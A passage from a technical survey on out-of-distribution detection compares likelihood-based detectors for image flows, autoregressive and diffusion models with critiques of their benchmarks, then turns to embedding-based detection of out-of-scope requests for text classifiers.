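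The identity also suggests a remedy. If r is a second model, then

average of log p(x) − log r(x) over q = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p),

and the entropy is gone. For ID data and a well-fitted p, the right-hand side is close to KL(ID‖r). OOD data score lower than that unless r fits them much worse than it fits the ID data. The second model therefore has to be reasonably good on inputs that nobody has seen yet, which is where most of the corrections run into trouble.

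### File size as a measure of complexity

An image's size after lossless compression is a practical measure of its complexity. A plain gray square shrinks to almost nothing, while random pixels hardly shrink at all. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues used this measure in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored 12 datasets.

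Models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihood to single-color images, followed by handwritten characters, digits, clothing, house numbers and then CIFAR-10 itself. Traffic signs, small ImageNet photographs and random pixels had the lowest likelihoods. Across all the images, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was about −0.77. The single-color and random images are extreme on both measures, so they must account for some of this correlation.

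A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only one thing. Serrà and colleagues took images of random pixels and averaged them over blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the part of the models' likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels, and proposes a likelihood ratio corrected for complexity.

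Serrà and colleagues' own correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A large S means that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its score of −0.5 is higher than the photograph's −1.0, so it ranks as less familiar. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that turns an image into b bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ.

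These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using a modern compressor called FLIF:

| OOD set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
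| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction works well on SVHN but does little for images that resemble CIFAR-10. Even Glow's 73.6% on CIFAR-100 is inflated, because the in-distribution images in the test were training images. The last row shows that Glow's score partly separates these training images from CIFAR-10's own test images, which are not unfamiliar.

Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of compressor. When Glow was trained on clothing images and digits were the OOD set, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, JPEG2000 was best at 97.4% and PNG worst at 78.7%. An operator without OOD examples can't tell in advance which compressor will work. Serrà and colleagues also tried using the smallest file that any compressor produced, but this changed little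 because FLIF nearly always produced the smallest one.

They report that larger models also help. With PNG, the AUROC on SVHN rises from 76.5% for a small Glow to 95.0% for a large one. But 95.0% is also their figure for the large model with FLIF, and elsewhere they give 78.7% for the large model with PNG. The other figures for the large model also match the FLIF results, so most of the apparent benefit of size probably comes from FLIF results being mislabelled as PNG.

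### A background model trained on damaged data

The second model can also be learned. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that each input combines a background with independent content. In a picture of a shirt, the background is the black area around the shirt. The log-likelihood is then the sum of a background term and a content term, and the background term can dominate. Across pictures of clothing and digits, the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels.

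Their method isolates the content as follows:

1. Train an autoregressive model p on the ID data.
2. Make damaged copies of the training data by replacing each pixel, with probability μ, by a random value. Train a model p₀ of the same design on these copies, optionally with a penalty on large weights.
3. Score a new input by log p(x) − log p₀(x). A low value means that it is unfamiliar.

The damage breaks up shapes but preserves general properties, such as how much of the picture is black. If p gives a black corner pixel a probability of 0.9 and p₀ gives it 0.8, that pixel adds only 0.1 to the score. A pixel on the shirt's collar with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 adds 2.3. RMD later applied the same subtraction to Gaussians fitted to features.

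The AUROCs below are averages over ten runs, with a classifier's top softmax probability for comparison:

| Test | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Top softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 8.9% | 99.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 9.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Genomics | 62.6% | 75.5% | 63.4% |

The genomics test, which later papers reused, is on bacterial DNA. The background here is the share of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. This share strongly affects the likelihood but hardly affects the likelihood ratio. The ratio reached an AUROC of 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers and the 69.0% that RMD later reached on a classifier trained from scratch. Unfamiliar bacteria were easier to detect the more they differed genetically from the known classes, with a correlation of 0.57.

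If the damage rate μ is too low, p₀ still learns the content, and the subtraction removes what the detector needs. If μ is too high, p₀ fails to learn the background as well. Ren, Liu and colleagues chose μ for the clothing model by testing the model on pictures of printed letters. The AUROC was 35.8% with μ = 0.1 and no weight penalty, and 79.8% with μ = 0.3 and a strong penalty. When they tried to avoid using OOD data by replacing the letters with clothing images that had 2% of their pixels damaged, the test favored μ = 0.1 instead.

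Both choices worked on the final test with digits, giving 99.6% and 95.8%, and the paper concludes that the method is easy to tune. That is fair for digits, but on the printed letters, the detector with μ = 0.1 and no penalty did worse than guessing, and with the strong penalty it reached only 41.4%. Tuning on the stand-ins would therefore have selected a detector that fails on printed letters.

### What coupling layers learn

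Ren, Liu and colleagues observed that background pixels dominate the likelihood, and Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside flows to see why. A coupling layer changes some pixel values b using a shift t and a scale s that it computes from the others:

y = (b + t) · exp(s).

The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training favors large ones. But a large s also magnifies y, and large values have low density under the Gaussian noise distribution. When s is large, y stays small only if −t is close to b, so the layer has to predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones.

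In this formula, if e = b + t is the prediction error, the scale that maximizes the likelihood is exp(s) = 1/|e|, and the value then contributes −log|e| plus a constant. Halving the error therefore raises the log-likelihood by log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per value, whatever the image shows. Large areas of one color are the easiest to predict and also compress well, which explains why images with smaller compressed sizes tend to get higher likelihoods.

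Layers in a flow usually predict pixels from their immediate neighbors. Kirichenko and colleagues prevented this in a flow trained on clothing by making each layer predict the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but the next two reconstructed digits almost perfectly, although the training data contained none. The first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, and the later layers decoded it.

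Two changes made this harder: a mask pattern that forces information through several layers before it returns to the same part of the image, and a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute s and t. Both changes gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on CelebA still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA portraits.

Including OOD examples in training did not solve the problem in general either. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and CelebA low likelihood, it separated those two sets but still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

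Replacing pixels with features helped much more. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on the 1,792 features of EfficientNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet. For a flow trained on CelebA, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 6.3% with pixels to nearly 100% with features. For one trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 6.0% to 73.3%, which is still weak for such an easy pair. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so having fewer dimensions can't be the main reason for the gain. The drawback is that the detector again depends on what information a classifier has kept.

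### A ratio to a general image model

If flows mostly learn what all photographs have in common, a general model of photographs should work well as the second model in a likelihood ratio. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using a model trained on 80 million small images from the web. The ratio measures how much better the ID model predicts an image than the general model does.

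This choice suits the identity's condition because a general model should fit most unfamiliar photographs reasonably well. Of the earlier corrections tested in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024), only this one had an AUROC above 60% on every OOD set. Trained on SVHN, it detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95.0%. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 94.1% on CelebA and 75.1% on SVHN, but only 62.0% on photographs of living rooms.

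CIFAR-10 is probably harder because its photographs are so varied. A general model fits it nearly as well as a specialized one, which leaves little room for OOD images to score lower. The method also needs a large, suitable outside dataset, which people working with DNA or medical scans may not have.

### Simple images in a flow's latent space

Osada and colleagues examined how image complexity affects the two terms of a flow's likelihood, the density of the noise vector z and the volume term. They simplified some CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, made others more complex by adding noise, and ran them through five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10. All five flows mapped simpler images to denser regions of the noise distribution, which for a Gaussian means closer to the center. In the three flows whose volume term varies with the image, that term was also higher for simpler images.

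Their explanation is an inequality:

(ε²/L²)(1 − P) ≤ C₁ · exp(complexity of x).

Here P is the probability that the noise distribution gives to a small ball of radius ε around z, L is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances nearby, and C₁ is a constant. As complexity falls, the right-hand side shrinks, so P or L must grow. A larger P means a denser region, and a larger L allows a larger volume term.

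The measurements are better evidence than the inequality, because a small ball in 3,072 dimensions has a probability P close to zero, and even a large relative increase in P barely changes 1 − P. Nearly all the adjustment would have to come from L, so the inequality would not force z toward the center.

Their correction uses complexity as a separate variable instead of subtracting it. The method records the JPEG2000 file size and the log density of z for each training image, and fits a Gaussian mixture to these pairs. It flags a new image if its pair is improbable under the mixture. For example, an image of a house number may have a log density that is ordinary for CIFAR-10 photographs in general, but not for photographs that compress as well as it does.

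With a flow called ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 91.9% and 99.9% on six sets of real images. The results depended on the flow, and a related design, iResNet, had an AUROC of 62.0% on small ImageNet photographs and 10.8% on random noise in blocks four pixels wide. Osada and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only whole datasets against one another, not new kinds of objects in otherwise similar pictures.

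### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

The methods above leave the image alone and correct its score. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon change the image instead. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to d-dimensional data with entropy H raises the entropy to at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H/d) + 2πeσ²).

If OOD images score too high because their entropy is low, adding noise should lower their scores. In a first experiment, Kim and Yoon added noise to house-number images but not to the ID images. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC approached 100% once the noise level σ exceeded about 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This procedure can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing which images are OOD. A flow that is sensitive to noise would also flag familiar images if they were noisy instead.

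The actual method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), decides how much noise to add from the image's similarity to the training data:

1. Store the features of the training images from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, after clipping unusually large values.
2. For a new image, find the largest cosine similarity λ between its features and the stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the pixels, with α = 0.4.
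4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.12.

Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with earlier corrections on ResFlow. The figures are AUROCs, with the training set first in each pair:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | MNIST vs FashionMNIST |
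|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Minus compressed size (PNG) | 79.4% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 99.1% | 34.1% |
| Ratio to background model | 85.1% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 96.4% | 8.7% |
| Mixture of complexity and density | 89.2% | 40.5% | 68.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| SPEM | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SPEM, noise without the image | 99.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
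| Similarity λ alone | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The last column shows how the older corrections can fail when the OOD images are more complex than the training images. Plain likelihood already detects clothing well after training on digits. Subtracting the compressed size spoils this, because clothing takes more bytes to store and so gets a larger deduction. The ratio does even worse, which by the identity means that the background model fits clothing worse than the model of clean digits does. The same happens with Glow in place of ResFlow on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the likelihood alone has an AUROC of 99.2%, the complexity score 52.7% and the ratio 10.8%.

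The mixture avoids these failures but scores only 40.5% on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Osada and colleagues had reported 99.9% for the same method, pair and type of flow. Kim and Yoon used PNG instead of JPEG2000 and trained the flow separately, and either difference could contribute to the gap.

Osada and colleagues also found that the complexity score and the background ratio fail on complex images, with AUROCs of 8.1% and 1.5% on SVHN against CIFAR-10. Their figures for the older methods should be treated with caution, because they report that plain PixelCNN++ likelihood has an AUROC of 83.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 1.9% on the reverse pair, the opposite of what other groups found. They may have counted high likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar image in that test.

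SPEM is by far the best of the corrections in the table, but the flow contributes almost nothing to its results. The similarity alone does at least as well on all five pairs, and feeding the flow pure noise works as well as feeding it the noisy image. More noise means lower likelihood, so the flow mostly converts the similarity into another number. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats the similarity. They interpret the result as a sign that entropy affects a flow's likelihood more than image content does.

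Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can still help when the similarity is unreliable. To test this, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of about 76%. SPEM then reached an AUROC of 78% to 82%. But the training set was SVHN, where the likelihood without any added noise reached at least 99.5% on the same three OOD sets, so using the unreliable similarity made detection much worse.

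SPEM also fails when its features don't separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In a test on altered digits, its AUROC was 100.0% for foggy digits, but 70.3% for shifted digits and 61.8% for rotated ones, about the same as using the similarity alone.

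## Typical sets, low-dimensional data and the limits of density

In the earlier example of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a perfect model gives unfamiliar samples from a narrower Gaussian a higher density than samples from its own distribution. The squared lengths of its own samples cluster around 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Those of the narrower samples are near 250, about 17 standard deviations lower, so a detector could recognize them if it also rejected inputs that are too close to the center.

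The density is highest at the center, but the region around the center has very little volume. Samples usually lie about 31.6 from the center. In a thin shell at half that distance, the density is e³⁷⁵ ≈ 10¹⁶³ times higher than in an equally thin shell at 31.6, but the volume is 2⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 10³⁰¹ times smaller. Probability is density times volume, so a sample is about 10¹³⁸ times less likely to fall in the inner shell. Nearly all samples fall in a narrow band of distances, which is the typical set of this Gaussian and does not include the point of highest density.

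For a general distribution p, the definition uses the entropy H, which is the average of −log p over the distribution's own samples. A batch of M inputs is typical if

| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. For a single input to the Gaussian above, the left side is ½ |‖x‖² − 1,000|. It is usually below 45 nats for the model's own samples and about 375 for the narrower ones.

### Testing a batch of inputs

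A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, although it gives them high likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* conjectures that house numbers lie outside the model's typical set, and proposes this test:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M images from held-out ID data, and compute how far each batch's average −log p(x) is from H.
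3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these batches pass.
4. Flag a new batch of M images if its average differs from H by more than the threshold, in either direction.

The figures below are the shares of OOD batches that the test flagged when it used Glow. The test flagged at most 2% of ID batches. NotMNIST is a set of printed letters.

| Training set vs OOD set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
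| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST vs NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet vs SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet vs CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose OOD images have an average log-likelihood 1.5 standard deviations above that of ID images. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the threshold for a single image is about 2.6 standard deviations, so most OOD images pass. For a batch of 25, the threshold falls to about 0.5 standard deviations, so nearly every OOD batch fails.

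A larger batch does not help if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same average likelihood. Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as portraits, and the CIFAR-10 average was even closer to H than the average for held-out portraits. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 printed letters.

The test also flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, even with 150 images per batch. The two datasets probably look too similar for the likelihood to separate them. The paper attributes the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes.

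By the definition, H should come from the model's own samples. When the paper's test used that H, it detected no batches of printed letters, even with 25 images per batch. The version that works compares the likelihoods of new images with those of real training images, so it doesn't strictly test whether the new images belong to the model's typical set.

### Testing one input

All the images in a batch must come from the same source. Choi and colleagues describe a web service that has no such batches because it gets one image from each of many anonymous users. Wang and colleagues tested a single-image version of the test, which measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the median for in-distribution images. They also proposed a different test based on white noise.

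Subtracting an autoregressive model's prediction from each pixel value and dividing by the usual size of the error leaves a sequence of residuals. If the predictions are accurate, the residuals of ID images are white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. A model trained on CIFAR-10 predicts portraits less well, so the outline of a face remains visible in the residuals and nearby residuals are correlated. The score is

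Q = d · Σ ρ̂ₗ²,

where d is the number of values in the image and ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between residuals l places apart. The sum covers only pairs in the same column of the image, where Wang and colleagues found the strongest correlations. With 3,072 values, white noise adds about 1 to the score at each distance l, whereas a correlation of only 0.1 adds about 31.

The table gives AUROCs for single images. The first three scores come from deep autoregressive models. The last comes from the white-noise test with a linear model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones and is equivalent to fitting a single Gaussian.

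| Training set vs OOD set | Likelihood | Distance from median | White noise | White noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 16% | 69% | 83% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 88% | 77% | 97% | 67% |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 15% | 78% | 93% | 99% |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 82% | 84% | 85% | 90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet vs SVHN | 5% | 93% | 62% | 99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet vs CIFAR-10 | 28% | 55% | 85% | 92% |

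Measuring the distance from the median fixes the worst failures, but it does worse than plain likelihood on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where low likelihood was already a good sign of unfamiliarity. The linear white-noise test does best on five of the six pairs. A linear model this simple can't recognize objects, so these datasets must differ in fine texture, and success on them is weak evidence that a method can detect new kinds of objects.

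Wang and colleagues therefore tried a harder test. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, after removing its vehicle classes and all its animal classes except insects. The white-noise test had an AUROC of 58% with the deep autoregressive model and 60% with the linear one. The AUROC rose to 84% when they subtracted a variational autoencoder's reconstruction from each image and applied the linear model to the remainder. On synthetic images with smaller differences in content, the white-noise test no longer consistently beat the likelihood.

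*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) introduces DoSE, which computes the likelihood or other statistics for the training inputs, fits a density to those values, and flags a new input if its values are rare. Suppose half the training images have log-likelihoods near −10 and the other half near −20. An image at −15 is exactly average, so the typicality test, which measures distance from the average, accepts it. DoSE flags it because no training image has a value near −15. DoSE works with any trained model and needs no labels or OOD examples. Morningstar and colleagues report that it outperformed other unsupervised detectors on established hard benchmarks.

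### Ensembles and clustered noise

The ensemble score of Choi and colleagues, called WAIC after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, penalizes disagreement between separately trained models:

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models.

A low WAIC means the input is unfamiliar. If three models give one image log-likelihoods of −100, −101 and −102, its WAIC is about −101.7. An image with log-likelihoods of −80, −95 and −110 has a higher average, but its WAIC is −245.

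WAIC will probably detect inputs whose high likelihood is an accident of one model's training. For autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, it raised the AUROC on adversarially altered inputs from 0% to 100%. It will probably miss atypical inputs to which all the models assign similarly high likelihoods. In a simulation with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the center, as was the likelihood.

Choi and colleagues were therefore surprised that WAIC, computed with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, rejected house numbers. It even beat a score that measured how far an image's noise vector was from the sphere where a Gaussian's samples should lie. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* repeated the experiment, also with five Glow models, but did not reproduce the result. The WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or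 were higher. Matching the original optimizer and stopping rule made no difference.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed the noise distribution instead of the score. A flow usually maps all its data to one Gaussian. If the data form two separate clusters, a continuous, invertible map can't split the Gaussian in two, so some density remains in the gap between the clusters. In a two-dimensional example, in-distribution points had an average log-likelihood of −3.25, and points in the gap averaged −4.87, nearly as high. With a mixture of two Gaussians as the noise distribution, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11.

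For images, Kamoi and Kobayashi placed the Gaussians far apart and assigned each training image to one of them beforehand, by its label or by clustering. They trained Glow on trousers and sneakers and tested it on digits. The digits became far less likely with two Gaussians than with one, as their average negative log-likelihood rose from 1,372 to 2,680. When the model had one Gaussian and trained on only one kind of clothing, the average for the digits was only 1,792 with trousers and 1,595 with sneakers, so simpler training data can't account for most of the improvement.

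The method needs compact, well-separated clusters. Single CIFAR-10 classes were too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used one cluster of images from each of two classes. Even then, the effect on Glow was limited. They conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex datasets.

### High density on a thin region

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give some images high density without ever generating them. Suppose a model in three dimensions spreads 99.9% of its probability over a flat disk about 1 unit wide and 0.00001 units thick, and the other 0.1% over a distant needle about 1 unit long and 0.00001 units thick. The needle has about 100,000 times less volume than the disk, so its density is about 100 times higher, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

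The disk extends in two directions and the needle in one, so the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of the model's density is 2 on the disk and 1 on the needle. Simple images, such as digits, vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so a model can give them high density but almost no probability. This explains why the failure depends on the training dataset. If a model trained on digits gave high density to pictures of clothing, which vary in more ways, the region containing those pictures would hold a lot of probability and the model would generate them.

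The detector flags an input if either its log-likelihood or its LID is low. It accepts an input only if both are high.

For a flow, the LID comes from the Jacobian of the map from noise to images. Its singular values measure how much the map stretches small steps in different directions, and the LID is the number of them above a cutoff. For a diffusion model, a different method adds a little noise to the image many times and records the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy. These directions point back toward the region where the density is concentrated, so the number of independent directions among them is the number in which the density does not extend. Subtracting it from the number of pixel values gives the LID. In both cases, Kamkari and colleagues choose the cutoff by matching a standard estimate of LID on the training images, so they need no OOD examples.

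Diffusion models also have likelihoods, because one can rewrite them as continuous flows. These are the AUROCs with and without LID, where Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters:

| Training set vs OOD set | Flow, likelihood | Flow, with LID | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, with LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| FashionMNIST vs Omniglot | 8.5% | 86.4% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
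| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Adding LID corrects the worst failures and, unlike some complexity corrections, doesn't worsen results on the pairs where likelihood already worked. But the way Kamkari and colleagues compute AUROC favors their method. Many combinations of the two thresholds reject the same share of ID images, and the calculation uses only the combination that catches the most OOD images. An operator without OOD examples can't know which combination that is. Under this calculation, the method also can't score below plain likelihood, because one option is to set the LID threshold so low that it has no effect.

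Portraits remain difficult for a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect as unfamiliar, probably because they are not much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs. A normalized autoencoder, which is designed for detection and produces somewhat worse images as a result, reached 88.7% on this task.

### Is the model wrong about these images?

The typical-set account assumes that high density on house numbers could be correct. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the high density is an error. The source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so its true density for such images should be zero.

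They also point out that such an error could be too small to notice. Suppose the true source produces a million different photographs with equal probability and never produces any of 100 possible house numbers. A model moves a thousandth of its probability from the photographs to the house numbers. Each house number is now about ten times as probable as each photograph, but the average negative log-likelihood of the photographs has risen by only 0.001 nats. Testing the model on held-out photographs or looking at its samples would probably not reveal the error.

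Real images could fit this pattern. Glow gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs by only about one bit per pixel value, although this adds up to an enormous difference over a whole image. House numbers would therefore have to occupy roughly half as much volume per value as the photographs, and slightly less than that for their total probability to be small.

Zhang and colleagues also argue against the typical-set account that if the source of CIFAR-10 could produce house numbers, the two sources would overlap, and no detector could separate them perfectly. This is true but matters little in practice. In the 1,000-dimensional example, both Gaussians cover the whole space, yet a test of squared length separates their samples almost perfectly.

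Their other argument is that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability therefore don't justify calling all heads unfamiliar. A better reason is that some other source, such as a two-headed coin, would produce it often, but this reason depends on which other sources one expects.

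Zhang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because every score has OOD sources that it can't detect. For example, moving every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the center, creates an obviously different source. But log densities under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution for both sources, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test can distinguish a single sample of one from a single sample of the other.

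If the high likelihoods are errors, the success of typicality tests needs another explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tests correct for these errors, since a mistakenly high likelihood is far from the average likelihood of training images. This fits the finding that H works better when estimated from training images than from the model's samples.

Estimation error is also compatible with the thin-region account. Kamkari and colleagues disagree, arguing that poor fit can't be the cause because their models gave OOD images higher likelihoods than the models' own samples. But this is what we would expect in the example with a million photographs, since nearly all the model's samples would be photographs. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the true density is close to zero on OOD images and that the model is wrong there. Their account explains why such an error can be large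 in density but tiny in probability.

We still don't know whether the true density of CIFAR-10 is high on house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption is untestable. Wang and colleagues showed that unfamiliar inputs can have high true density. They used a variational autoencoder as the data source so that they could estimate the true density, and made outliers by setting half of its random vector to zero, which moves the vector toward the center of the noise distribution. These outliers had higher density than ordinary samples, and a PixelCNN++ trained on the ordinary samples correctly gave the outliers higher likelihood. An energy-based model, a type that sometimes gives house numbers low likelihood, separated the two groups much less than it should have. Low likelihood for unfamiliar images therefore doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

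### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh object to using density to measure unfamiliarity, even when the model is perfect. An invertible function changes how an input is described without losing any information, but it also changes the density, just as the volume term does in a flow. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8. If the same data are described by z = x⁴, the density is divided by the slope 4x³ and becomes 1/(2x²), which is 12.5 at the first point and 0.78 at the second, reversing their order. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any points. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable function can give the points almost any ranking. Another kind of function can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

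Ordinary pixel values can mislead a detector too. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are black or almost black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. The black and near-black shades cover a region of color space 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. The detector therefore flags only the dark gray, although a person would pick out the white pixels as unusual.

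Le Lan and Dinh conclude that, given unlimited data, a detector's decisions should not depend on the choice of coordinates. According to a summary by TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. One can defend density by arguing that the choice of coordinates reflects useful knowledge about which differences matter. But the user then has to justify that choice, which is close to what Le Lan and Dinh ask for.

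Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can make an impossible input look familiar. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, and that deep models assign positive density everywhere anyway. Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore holds for an ideal detector that uses the exact density of noise-free images, but not for one built on a trained model.

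The coordinate problem is compatible with all the other accounts, because it concerns what density can define rather than why a particular model assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. It also can't fully explain the failures, because PixelCNN fails on the same datasets as Glow even though it computes the probability of whole-number pixel values, and an invertible relabeling of those values leaves that probability unchanged.

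Ratios of two densities avoid the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. In the example with density 2x, dividing by a background that is uniform in x gives a ratio of 2x whether the coordinate is x or x⁴. This is an argument for the likelihood ratios used to correct for complexity, but the background model is still a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

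## Detecting unfamiliar text with classifier and encoder embeddings

Suppose a customer asks a banking assistant how long to boil an egg. The assistant's classifier has to choose one of the intents it knows, such as a balance request or a transfer, so without a detector the assistant might reply with an account balance. Most detectors for text measure distances between feature vectors, as the image detectors do.

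### One vector for a whole text

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one at every layer, but a distance score needs a single vector for the whole text. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words, place a special token at the start of the text, and its vector can represent the whole. One can also average the vectors of all the tokens. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared the two methods on RoBERTa and found almost no difference in detection.

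Averaging is still common. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which screens prompts for harmful content, averages the token vectors of the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance to a "safe" and an "unsafe" mean. Averaging loses information, since token values of 1 and 3 have the same mean as 2 and 2. *AP-OOD* (2026) instead uses attention pooling, which gives tokens different weights. In models that predict the next token, only the last token's vector depends on the whole text, so detectors usually use that vector.

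The image scores then need no further changes. For the banking assistant, each intent is a class, and the egg question should be far from all of them.

### Requests outside the known intents

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned several networks to classify intents and compared scores on them. These are their results for CLINC's out-of-scope requests, where the CNN is a small convolutional network:

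| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
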